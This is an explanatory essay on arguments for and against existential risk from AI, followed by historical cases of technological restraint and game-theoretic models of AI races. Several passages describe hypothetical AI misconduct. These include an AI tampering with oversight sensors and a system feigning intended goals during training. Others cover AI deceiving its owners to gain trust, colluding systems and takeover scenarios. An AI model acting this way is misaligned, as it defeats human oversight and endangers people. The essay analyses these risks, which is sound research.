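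## Objections to the basic argument for existential risk from AI

The speed of AI progress matters much more if very capable AI would be dangerous. Many people who think it would be dangerous rely on one basic argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reconstructed that argument from her reading and many conversations, then listed sixteen gaps in it. She hadn't reviewed the literature first, and she warned that others might already have filled some of the gaps.

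### The argument in three steps

The argument is about AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person:

1. Such systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. Systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future from humans, so the future will probably be bad.

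There are several reasons to expect AI to have goals. Goals are useful because an owner can give a system an objective and leave it to work out how to reach it. Training might also produce goals that nobody intended. According to "coherence arguments", a system with conflicting preferences has a reason to make them consistent, so weak goals might grow into stronger ones.

An AI's goals might be bad because nobody knows how to write down what humans want, or how to give an AI any specific goal. It is easy to think of goals that would work well for a while and then lead to disaster, such as maximizing a company's revenue. Most goals would also give an AI a reason to gather resources and power, which would bring it into conflict with people. The AI might win quickly, through better technology and strategy, or gradually, by accumulating more money and influence than people have.

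All three steps have to hold. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers each likely, but says that changing its view of any one would change its estimate of the overall risk.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, defended the argument after changing it in two ways. They count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, however it works internally. They also look beyond slightly superhuman systems, and expect developers to keep building more capable ones until some can overpower humanity. They think this would probably end in catastrophe unless researchers make big advances in alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

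### Whether AI will have dangerous goals

Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A utility maximizer gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. It has reason to seek control of nearly everything, because almost any resource could raise the score a little. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they may still fight if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

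A system can also tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace imagined a household robot built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without searching for strange new ways to do it, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded. Customers might prefer this, just as employers often prefer staff who keep to their role. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 restatement of the basic argument, gives the example of horses, which have weak goals and are plausibly worth much more than they would be if they zealously optimized for something.

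If this gap matters, an AI working for Walmart will plan and forecast as a good manager would, but it won't invent a way to control everyone's brains in order to raise profits.

Jenner and Treutlein agree that an AI can drive a car across town without being dangerous. They worry about objectives that humanity as a whole currently can't achieve. A system that reliably achieves one must find methods that people haven't found, and they expect most of those methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also keeps making objectives harder. For example, an AI that can win an election by placing ads well has a harder job once the other party also has an AI.

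That is a good reply for open-ended projects, but a new route doesn't have to be dangerous. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better than earlier programs had, without needing power over anyone. The objection therefore still blocks the inference that a useful AI will want to control everything. How reassuring this is depends on how many valuable jobs require an AI to plan freely in the world.

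The second gap is that nobody has measured how strong the pressures toward goal-directedness are, or the minimum goal-directedness a disaster requires. Coherence arguments don't even guarantee steady movement in one direction. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still run in a circle.

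In the mild future Grace describes, customers mostly want systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Companies build these systems easily, and highly agentic systems are a small part of the economy.

Demand has since moved toward agents. AI systems now work through tasks that take people hours, and they write most of Anthropic's code. This shift supports the economic reason for expecting goal-directed AI. It is much weaker evidence for the dangerous kind of goal-directed AI, because a system can work through a long task as a conscientious employee would and then stop.

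Jenner and Treutlein mostly set timing aside and ask whether humanity will ever reach a safe state. They think this would require something as hard as preventing everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. They expect any system capable of something that hard to be dangerous by default, though they admit relying on "fuzzy intuitions". Without measurements of these pressures, nobody can be confident about when the danger would arrive.

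### Whether the goals would be bad

People disagree about values, even after a lot of thought. Grace argued that human values are therefore a region rather than a single point, and that a future run by an AI with values inside that region might be no worse than one run by other people. A wider region contains values that incentives can keep in check, as they do with most evil people. If AI systems' values fall in these regions, someone who heard a system's intentions couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human.

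Jenner and Treutlein accept that some differences are harmless. Suppose the score an AI gives an outcome never differs by more than ε from the score people would give it. Then the outcome the AI scores highest can be at most 2ε worse, by human standards, than the best one available, because the AI overrates the first by at most ε and underrates the second by at most ε.

But they expect a different kind of error, small in familiar situations and enormous in a few others. In their main example, an AI tampers with all the sensors that people use to check on it, so that things look fine when they aren't. If the AI's scores matched people's to within one point out of 100 in every ordinary situation, but it gave the tampering 1,000 points, its average error could be tiny, yet an AI that searches for the highest score would choose to tamper. So Grace is right that imperfect values needn't be fatal,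 but a small average error isn't enough to make a powerful optimizer safe.

Grace next objects that the differences between AI and human values may be small in practice. People also learn values largely from examples, so an AI that learned from plenty of good examples might differ from its trainers about as much as people differ from one another. If people trained an AI to care about what a particular person cares about, they would then find it hard to tell the AI's values from that person's.

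She acknowledged one large exception, which is that a system might realize it is in training and pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she questioned whether pretending would protect the system's original goals, since training changes a system however it behaves. She said she didn't know the details well enough to comment with much authority.

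Jenner and Treutlein argue that the main problem is what developers reward. Human judges can only reward what looks good to them, so an AI that maximized their approval would be unsafe even if it predicted that approval perfectly, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

Language models have strengthened the objection in one respect, because they understand ordinary human wishes well. As a commenter wrote in a LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the worry was more compelling when understanding natural language seemed hard. But an AI can know what people want without caring about it, so this progress addresses only part of the worry.

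Yudkowsky made the related claim in 2009 that human value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything people care about but left out boredom, an AI following that list might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing a list from memory is much more likely to omit a whole component than a system that learns from many examples. If she is right, an AI could fail to match a person's values exactly and still create a world about as good, to that person, as the best possible utopia.

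Jenner and Treutlein answered that a face generator only has to produce more of what it has already seen, whereas superhuman work has no examples to copy. One system could instead search for whatever another system rates most highly, but the image that a face detector rates as most facelike isn't a face. Grace wondered in the interview why anyone would use the maximized version if it looked so wrong. Her objection holds while people choose which outputs to use, but she agreed that a system that escaped their control and started maximizing for itself would be a concern. The objection therefore defeats the missing-nose version of fragility but not the version based on maximization.

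The last gap in this step is that an AI may not care about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money to invest in playing better. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead in ordinary decisions, so they may have little reason to build AI that does. The world would then contain many clever systems that work on near-term problems and have no use for vast schemes.

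One interviewer suggested that systems with long-term goals would eventually spread, because they would try hardest to survive. Grace agreed that this pressure exists, but pointed out that humans also select for other things. Cows, for example, are very successful because they taste good, even though they don't have long-term plans.

Jenner and Treutlein replied that goals extending only a few years ahead are dangerous enough if an AI can take over the world within a year, as they believe it eventually could. But this reply assumes much of the third step of the argument. If a takeover would take a long time or many resources, short-term goals offer real protection. AI's current ability to complete long tasks doesn't settle whether it has long-term goals, because the length of a task doesn't measure how far ahead a system's goals extend.

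### Whether AI could take control

Most of the remaining gaps concern power. Grace doubted that a single brilliant AI could outdo everyone, since people owe much of their power to shared discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than him might speed up one project considerably, but it wouldn't replace a whole society of researchers.

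Such an AI would also depend on the role society gave it. Grace imagined it doing impressive work, which its owners would sell, keeping the money, while everyone got the resulting technology. But she guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and working together, which could cancel much of this objection.

Jenner and Treutlein answered Grace's points about power with a general argument rather than one by one. They replied that later systems would be even more capable, and that some would eventually be able to overpower humanity. This assumes that people's defenses don't keep up, but people could learn to control AI better in the meantime and use some systems to watch the others. In the comments on their response, one of them conceded that it hadn't addressed this well, and said that things could still go wrong if AI systems colluded. He also described a failure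 in which AI systems obey the law and humans own everything on paper, but people find it harder and harder to get what they want. Grace's objection is a good reason to doubt that a slightly superhuman AI would take over quickly, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of control.

People with good tools are another obstacle. An AI artist of 2022 would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 who also used AI. Having the ability built in helps most with quick, small tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator. In the world Grace imagined, autonomous agents would do well in rapidly changing situations, while people with tools would do most advanced science.

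That division of labor is already weakening, since AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. People are more closely involved in the rest, so combinations of people and tools remain competitive for now. A reader of Grace's essay argued that once AI was faster and more capable than humans, two AI systems would work together better than a human and an AI. That seems right for any work that doesn't need a person's judgment or consent. Keeping a person in charge also doesn't help much if the objective is itself dangerous, which is why Jenner and Treutlein apply their argument to people and AI acting together.

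Employers may also avoid AI because they can't trust it. Even a system with good values is less useful if nobody can verify them, so people might keep the jobs where trust matters and AI is only slightly better. This would slow adoption, but competition would push employers to use AI anyway, especially if other people would bear most of the harm when a system misbehaved. A large enough advantage in performance could also outweigh the distrust, and a system that set out to deceive its owners would try to earn their trust first.

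Grace uses "headroom" to mean the room for improvement above human performance. Nobody can beat a good player at tic-tac-toe. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, the best possible designer can improve them by only about 5%. Chaos limits how well even the cleverest forecaster can predict systems such as the weather. Where headroom is small, advertising improves but resistance to it soon does too, brilliant AI prosecutors face AI defense lawyers who are also brilliant, and science advances quickly for a short time before slowing down again.

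Jenner and Treutlein rightly answered that the argument doesn't require headroom everywhere. It is enough if AI can become better at taking over the world than people are at defending it. They thought most readers would agree that it can and gave no detailed case. Grace also guessed that there is a lot of headroom, so the objection raises an open question about attack and defense more than it offers a strong reason for comfort.

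She then questioned whether intelligence outweighs other advantages, such as money, allies and a good reputation. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which helps them but comes nowhere near giving them control of the world. If other advantages matter this much, AI systems may fail to gain power because they can't vote or own property and people treat them with suspicion.

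Comparisons between people can't show what a much larger gap in ability would do. Grace anticipated this and replied that the gap between mediocre and excellent people is already large for some skills, including chess. But skill at chess doesn't help much in gaining power, whereas skill at persuasion might. In her own scenario, AI systems speak so movingly that people are constantly at risk of willingly handing them power. She is right that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success, but an AI could use it to acquire the other advantages.

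A takeover may also be a poor way to achieve most goals. Grace gives the example of her own desire for good romance. Controlling the universe would probably help a little, but it would take far too much effort for the benefit. She also describes a harmless superintelligence that tries to maximize Amazon's market share within broad legality. People buy an enormous amount, perhaps too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

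This objection is strong for AI with modest or easily satisfied goals but weak for utility maximizers. Suppose an AI would get everything it wants from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. If it can get 80% of what it wants by working within the rules, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 80%. But if it wants as many paperclips as the universe can hold, it can get almost none of them by working legally within one planet's economy, so even a small chance of a successful takeover is worth taking.

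The amount of AI also matters. A group of systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but a group as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could. Grace came to think the question is how much mental work goes toward each set of goals. An AI with bad goals may have to spend most of its time on what its owners want, or they will stop running it. If AI starts as a tiny share of all thinking and takes decades to become most of it, people will get a lot of practice at stopping small grabs for power.

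The arrival may be less gradual than that if, as Chan and colleagues estimate, one company's computers could do the work of millions of researchers. Even so, the objection is right that the basic argument lacks any estimate of how much AI there would be or how much of its effort would go toward its own goals.

Grace also included the dispute over how suddenly AI will improve. Slower improvement would rule out the fastest route to disaster, but disaster could still happen gradually.

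Her last objection about power is that words such as "control" and "alignment" are vague. Worries about control and alignment might fade as the fear of a "population bomb" did, when events did not match a compelling abstract argument. She expected people could clarify the concepts without ruining the argument. A reader replied that vagueness is a reason to worry, since people would have to explain these concepts to an AI. Neither point changes the probability of disaster much unless someone finds a specific confusion.

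### The comparison with corporations

Grace ended by applying the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from those of people in general, and they can do far more than any individual, so by the same reasoning they should destroy the world. Corporations do seek power and cause serious problems, but people and governments mostly keep them under control, and many people are glad they exist. A future with AI might be similar.

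Jenner and Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each consists of a fairly small number of people, who only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. One LessWrong commenter instead thought large corporations could become an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. Grace raised the possibility that corporations are already destroying humanity, but too slowly to have finished yet, and that AI could speed them up.

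A corporation needs human workers, some of whom will refuse to take part in a plan to destroy humanity or will report it, while an AI system might not need their cooperation. But Grace had already pointed out that anyone who relies on such differences has to include them in the argument. Besides greater intelligence and imperfect goals, the argument must then also assume that AI can grow far beyond human organizations, coordinate well, and do without people's consent. The comparison with corporations no longer refutes the argument once it includes these assumptions.

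### Why the gaps don't remove the risk

Many of these objections have the form "this might be less bad than people think", which isn't a reason to expect safety. Grace concluded that existential risk was "a reasonable concern" because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly, but she didn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. In the later interview, she said none of her counterarguments was decisive, and roughly estimated a 19% chance that the world would be destroyed. She thought her estimate might have risen since, partly because the pandemic had shown her how badly people can respond to an obvious danger.

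Three uncertain steps can easily produce a probability of about 19%, since each step need only be about 57% likely given the steps before it. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, someone would need to be about 97% sure of every step. The gaps Grace identifies are a good reason to doubt that such confidence is justified, but much stronger objections would be needed to show that the risk is negligible.

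In AI Impacts' 2024 restatement, she and her co-writers called the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and listed seven counterarguments, which still included the ones about headroom, people with tools, and corporations. Short-term goals and distrust of AI no longer had their own entries, but the page was unfinished, so this may mean little. The new version is also more careful, requiring only that some superhuman systems have goals and assuming that nobody makes a special effort to prevent disaster. It adds that even if developers could choose an AI's goals, different developers would choose different ones, and the safest systems might not be the ones that spread.

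AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, also a draft, concludes that AI appears to pose a substantial existential risk, though no known argument is conclusive. It also lists some general reasons for doubt: human extinction is rare, nobody has tested this style of reasoning against events, and there are few plausible, detailed scenarios.

### Ten arguments instead of one

Refuting the basic argument wouldn't settle whether AI is an existential risk, because people have other reasons to worry. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) listed arguments with selected counterarguments and asked readers to vote on each argument.

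| Argument | Reasoning | A counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents with harmful goals gain the power to achieve them | Competence may not beat other forms of power |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so a more able "species" would dominate humans | Elephants don't clearly dominate beetles |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | People already use far superior software without losing power |
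| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may help people take part faster |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that others consider catastrophic | Anything that empowers people could do this |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous inventions and widens access to them | Inventions that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon |
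| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI, so it may have harmful side effects | The harms may not be large enough to threaten humanity |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too |
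| Expert opinion | Typical experts see a real chance of extinction | They have no record of forecasting such events well |

Several of the arguments in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* don't require AI to have goals of its own. The argument from human non-alignment, for example, applies even if an AI is perfectly obedient. The list gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on policy today. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might regard the other two futures as a terrible loss.

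Obedient AI could also help terrorists, who currently struggle to recruit talented people because so few share their aims. If money could buy skilled mental work for any purpose, this shortage would limit them less. AI Impacts judged that such dangers raise the risk, but not massively. Most of Grace's objections about AI's values don't apply to these dangers, because a terrorist would want an AI that faithfully serves its user.

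LessWrong readers criticized *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One called the selected counterarguments consistently bad and said the reply to the catastrophic tools argument was too easy to dismiss, since AI can already predict protein structures. Another was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well. One commenter was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling argument. Others replied that experts had once dismissed the danger and that their forecasts change with the wording of the question.

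The list is also hard to turn into a probability. One commenter suggested asking readers how likely they would consider a catastrophe if they had seen only one of the arguments. Those answers couldn't simply be added up because, as Grace and Young noted, several arguments describe the same scenario in different terms. Ten independent dangers, each with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give about a 26% chance of at least one, but if all ten arguments described the same danger, the chance could still be 3%.

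## Technologies people chose not to pursue, and slowing AI

If advanced AI could be catastrophic, one obvious response is to build it more slowly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that the people most worried about AI had hardly considered this. She wrote that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to stop people from building a dangerous one. She didn't think stopping people was obviously harder, and she wanted both tasks held to the same standard.

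Grace's idea of slowing down AI included a general fall in AI funding, a shift of people and money away from the riskiest systems, and a halt to certain kinds of work until researchers could be confident they were safe. She tentatively guessed that some attempt to slow AI in the near term would be good, but said she could go either way. She said her main point was that people should think about it.

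### Restraint is common

Grace argued that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time, although many people assume that somebody will build any technology that is possible and valuable. Her examples included nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming). The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though by her figures the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. As far as she knew, countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it.

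A technology can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but serious efforts to develop penicillin as a drug didn't begin until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace inferred that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Her list contained more leads than findings, and she was guessing at the value of most of the technologies. She took some inspiration from *Paths Untaken*, a survey of technological restraint by the researcher Matthijs Maas, and from GPT-3.

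AI Impacts then began to check such cases one at a time in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on that actor. For example, the project would include a company that drops a profitable drug because people object to how the company would have to test it, but not one that drops a drug because the factory would cost too much.

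The test fits AI well if developers would collect the profits while everyone shared the danger, but badly if AI would probably kill its makers too, because they would then have no temptation to resist. Grace thought AI that dangerous would be no more useful to its builders than a machine for spreading caviar on roads. She thought people might still build it by mistake, but that no deep economic force would push them to.

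### Three cases in detail

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the project, investigated in 2023. It also names many that the project has not investigated, such as airships, fracking and construction with nuclear explosives.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | Since 1974 |
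| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Protesters, voters, governments and regulators | Since 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | Ethics review boards | Since 1974 |

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) discusses geoengineering, specifically a plan to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger put the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Until 2006, a taboo limited publication on the subject to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared each year. But as of March 2023 nobody had carried out an outdoor experiment, though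 researchers had attempted two since 2010. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and small environmental groups campaigned against each proposed experiment.

Governments say they won't use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, and showing that requires experiments. Opponents could therefore prevent its use by stopping the research, without winning the argument over use itself.

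The trillions of dollars in global benefits overstate any single country's incentive, though. Heninger estimated that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. He also thought a coastal city could build its own flood defenses for the same price or less.

Nuclear power is a better documented case, and outcomes varied more by country. According to Heninger's study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. When a later Italian government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum.

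The United States never banned nuclear power, but made it extremely expensive. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half finished. To estimate the loss, Heninger considered a case where 20% of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal. He thought nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal under better rules, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year.

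But by the same estimate, nuclear power would cost about as much as natural gas, which had grown to 40% of American electricity by 2022. A power company would therefore gain little by choosing nuclear power over gas. Most of the benefit would be cleaner air and a more stable climate, which the company can't sell.

Germany went further and gave up plants that were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every nuclear plant in the country. Heninger cites an estimate that, each year, closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution, while avoiding $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. Construction costs can't explain this decision. But the case fits the project's test less well in another respect, because an accident in Germany would have harmed Germans,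 and the government may just have misjudged its own country's interests.

Some of this restraint is now weakening. The World Bank decided to lift its decades-long ban on financing nuclear energy, according to Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost To Industry*. A commentator welcomes Italy's change of course on nuclear energy in The European's *Italy’s nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear*.

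### The months that challenge trials might have saved

The third case is the least convincing. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, rather than waiting for them to catch it naturally. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) concedes that people never fully resisted this technology, because review boards have approved such trials for dozens of diseases. For COVID-19, however, the first one came only after several vaccines had been approved in the usual way.

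Heninger estimated that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 to 1.4 million people there. He took two months' share of each total, about $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and around 100,000 deaths. His second method, which compared deaths in the years before and after the vaccine, gave only 20,000 deaths for the same two months. He thought both estimates were probably too low.

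The two-month figure is itself doubtful. Heninger assumed that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began. But he also reported that preparation takes at least eight months, since researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill. If they had started at the beginning of January 2020, they would have been ready in September at the earliest, and a two-month trial would have finished in about November, when the ordinary trials did. He also considered skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but he called that very speculative.

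Other estimates vary widely. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a study that estimated a saving of one to eight months, while *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that the trials might not have saved any time and that ordinary trials were better.

The case is more useful for showing how incentives affect the people who decide. American review boards date from a 1974 law that Congress passed after a series of scandals, including one in which researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. People blame a board if it approves a study that goes wrong, but hardly anyone notices if it blocks one that would have saved thousands of lives, and the researchers can't appeal. Boards therefore have strong reasons to be cautious, and they don't share in the profits from going faster.

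### Who was tempted, and how strongly

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa wrote that it was unclear who could have captured the value in any of the three cases, and so whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He considered this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. Heninger thought Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, but Korzekwa wasn't sure, since demand for the vaccines was not changing that quickly.

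Korzekwa still thought the cases showed the power of social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. He expected that Pfizer would have lost its standing in medicine, and possibly ceased to exist as a company, if it had infected volunteers in defiance of the rules. An oil executive who paid to have particles sprayed into the sky to protect his business would look like a villain. Memorable incidents also help norms last. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study.

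This restraint was not necessarily wise. Korzekwa thought the public was gravely mistaken to support the current nuclear safety rules, and Heninger estimated how many people died because others were cautious. Grace argued that ignorant regulators could still slow AI, because disrupting something is much easier than making it work well. The example of the American nuclear industry supports her argument. But regulators who don't understand a field may also slow its safety research.

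The collection also can't show how often restraint succeeds. As with its bounties for sudden jumps, AI Impacts looked for examples and didn't count the worrying but tempting technologies that people pursued anyway.

### Szilárd's secret

Grace had studied earlier attempts at restraint while working as a research assistant at MIRI in 2015. One was the physicist Leó Szilárd's effort to keep nuclear weapons from Germany. Weart, a historian of physics, writes that only Szilárd had concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years before fission was discovered.

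Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts that the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's findings, nobody knows which of the two he intended.

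His next attempt, after the discovery of fission in late 1938, went better. Szilárd and a few colleagues asked other physicists to withhold sensitive papers. Scientists build their careers on being first, so some authors sent their papers to journals to establish the date but asked the editors to delay printing them. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd recalled that he and the physicist Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

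Then Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI reports that his publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs and largely ended the secrecy effort. The second claim seems too strong, because AI Impacts describes Szilárd as the leading advocate of secrecy among American physicists in May 1940, by which time he and his allies had persuaded many scientists and editors. Grace concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

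A single refusal did enormous damage, which counts against any plan that needs every laboratory to cooperate. Szilárd is also an odd model for slowing AI, because he wanted secrecy so that his side would win a race. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and suggested that America pursue them too. An AI company that keeps its methods secret may similarly slow its rivals without being any more cautious in what it builds. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map.

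### Asilomar

The biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s wanted everyone to stop, including themselves. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to other DNA in 1972, and planned to insert it into a common gut bacterium. Berg decided not to continue after another scientist objected. A year later, a new method made such combinations far easier, and worried researchers asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

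In July 1974, a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments. Some scientists disagreed, but all of them complied. In February 1975, the conference at Asilomar, California, ended the moratorium and recommended safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of its funding, but gradually relaxed them, and by 2015 the rules restricted very little.

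This was a complete halt to promising research, and scientists organized it without a treaty or a law. Several conditions made it easier. It lasted about seven months and covered three types of experiment. The field was only a few years old, its most respected researchers led the effort, and one funder could enforce much of what followed. The organizers also excluded military uses and human genetic engineering from the discussion, which avoided the questions governments might have had the strongest reasons to disagree about.

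MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference adds that the feared dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The pause probably improved laboratory safety anyway. It may also have prevented government regulation, so some participants had a selfish reason to cooperate.

### Whether rivals would race

The most common objection to slowing AI is that a less careful company or country would simply get there first. Grace answered with three simple games. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the second game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. In the third, destruction is certain. These are the average results for one player:

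| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building the technology is always the better choice if there is no risk of catastrophe, and never if catastrophe is certain. If the risk is 50%, each player should do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

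With the same payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the risk of extinction is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those levels, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Grace cites a median risk estimate among AI researchers of only 5% to 10%, which counts against her argument under these payoffs. However, they treat extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, a mutual halt is stable at any risk above about 8%.

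The 90% limit doesn't change, however. Once a rival has decided to build, the chance of extinction in the model is the same whether or not anyone else joins, so a player might as well join. Greater fear of extinction makes a halt easier to keep, but in this model it doesn't help after somebody breaks the halt.

Grace's more detailed model weakens that conclusion because one side's safety work can also protect the other. In her example, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. A player who does the same wins half the time, while one who works only on safety never wins, but half of that work carries over to the rival. In this model, the best strategy is to work only on safety. Roughly, this cuts the 14% risk by half, or 7 percentage points, whereas racing avoids only half of a 5% chance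 that the rival will spoil a good outcome, or 2.5 points.

By the same rough arithmetic, racing would be better if less than about 18% of the safety work carried over. The share could easily fall below that if a rival distrusts the work or is in too much of a hurry to use it. Grace said her models were flawed and claimed only that the case for racing isn't obvious, which the models do support.

She also thought people were too quick to assume that slowing AI would require a worldwide treaty that everyone would be tempted to break. People often act alike without an agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it's a bad idea, and even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful don't wear them in the street, because it would seem strange. If governments came to see dangerous AI as a threat to themselves, they might pass similar laws without negotiating. And if only fear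 of China keeps the United States from slowing down, she argued, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

### Why AI may be harder to restrain

A company can profit from AI much more easily than a country can profit from clean air. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, so policymakers will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. AI also offers military advantages to the governments that would have to regulate it. None of the three cases AI Impacts investigated combines large private profits with large military gains.

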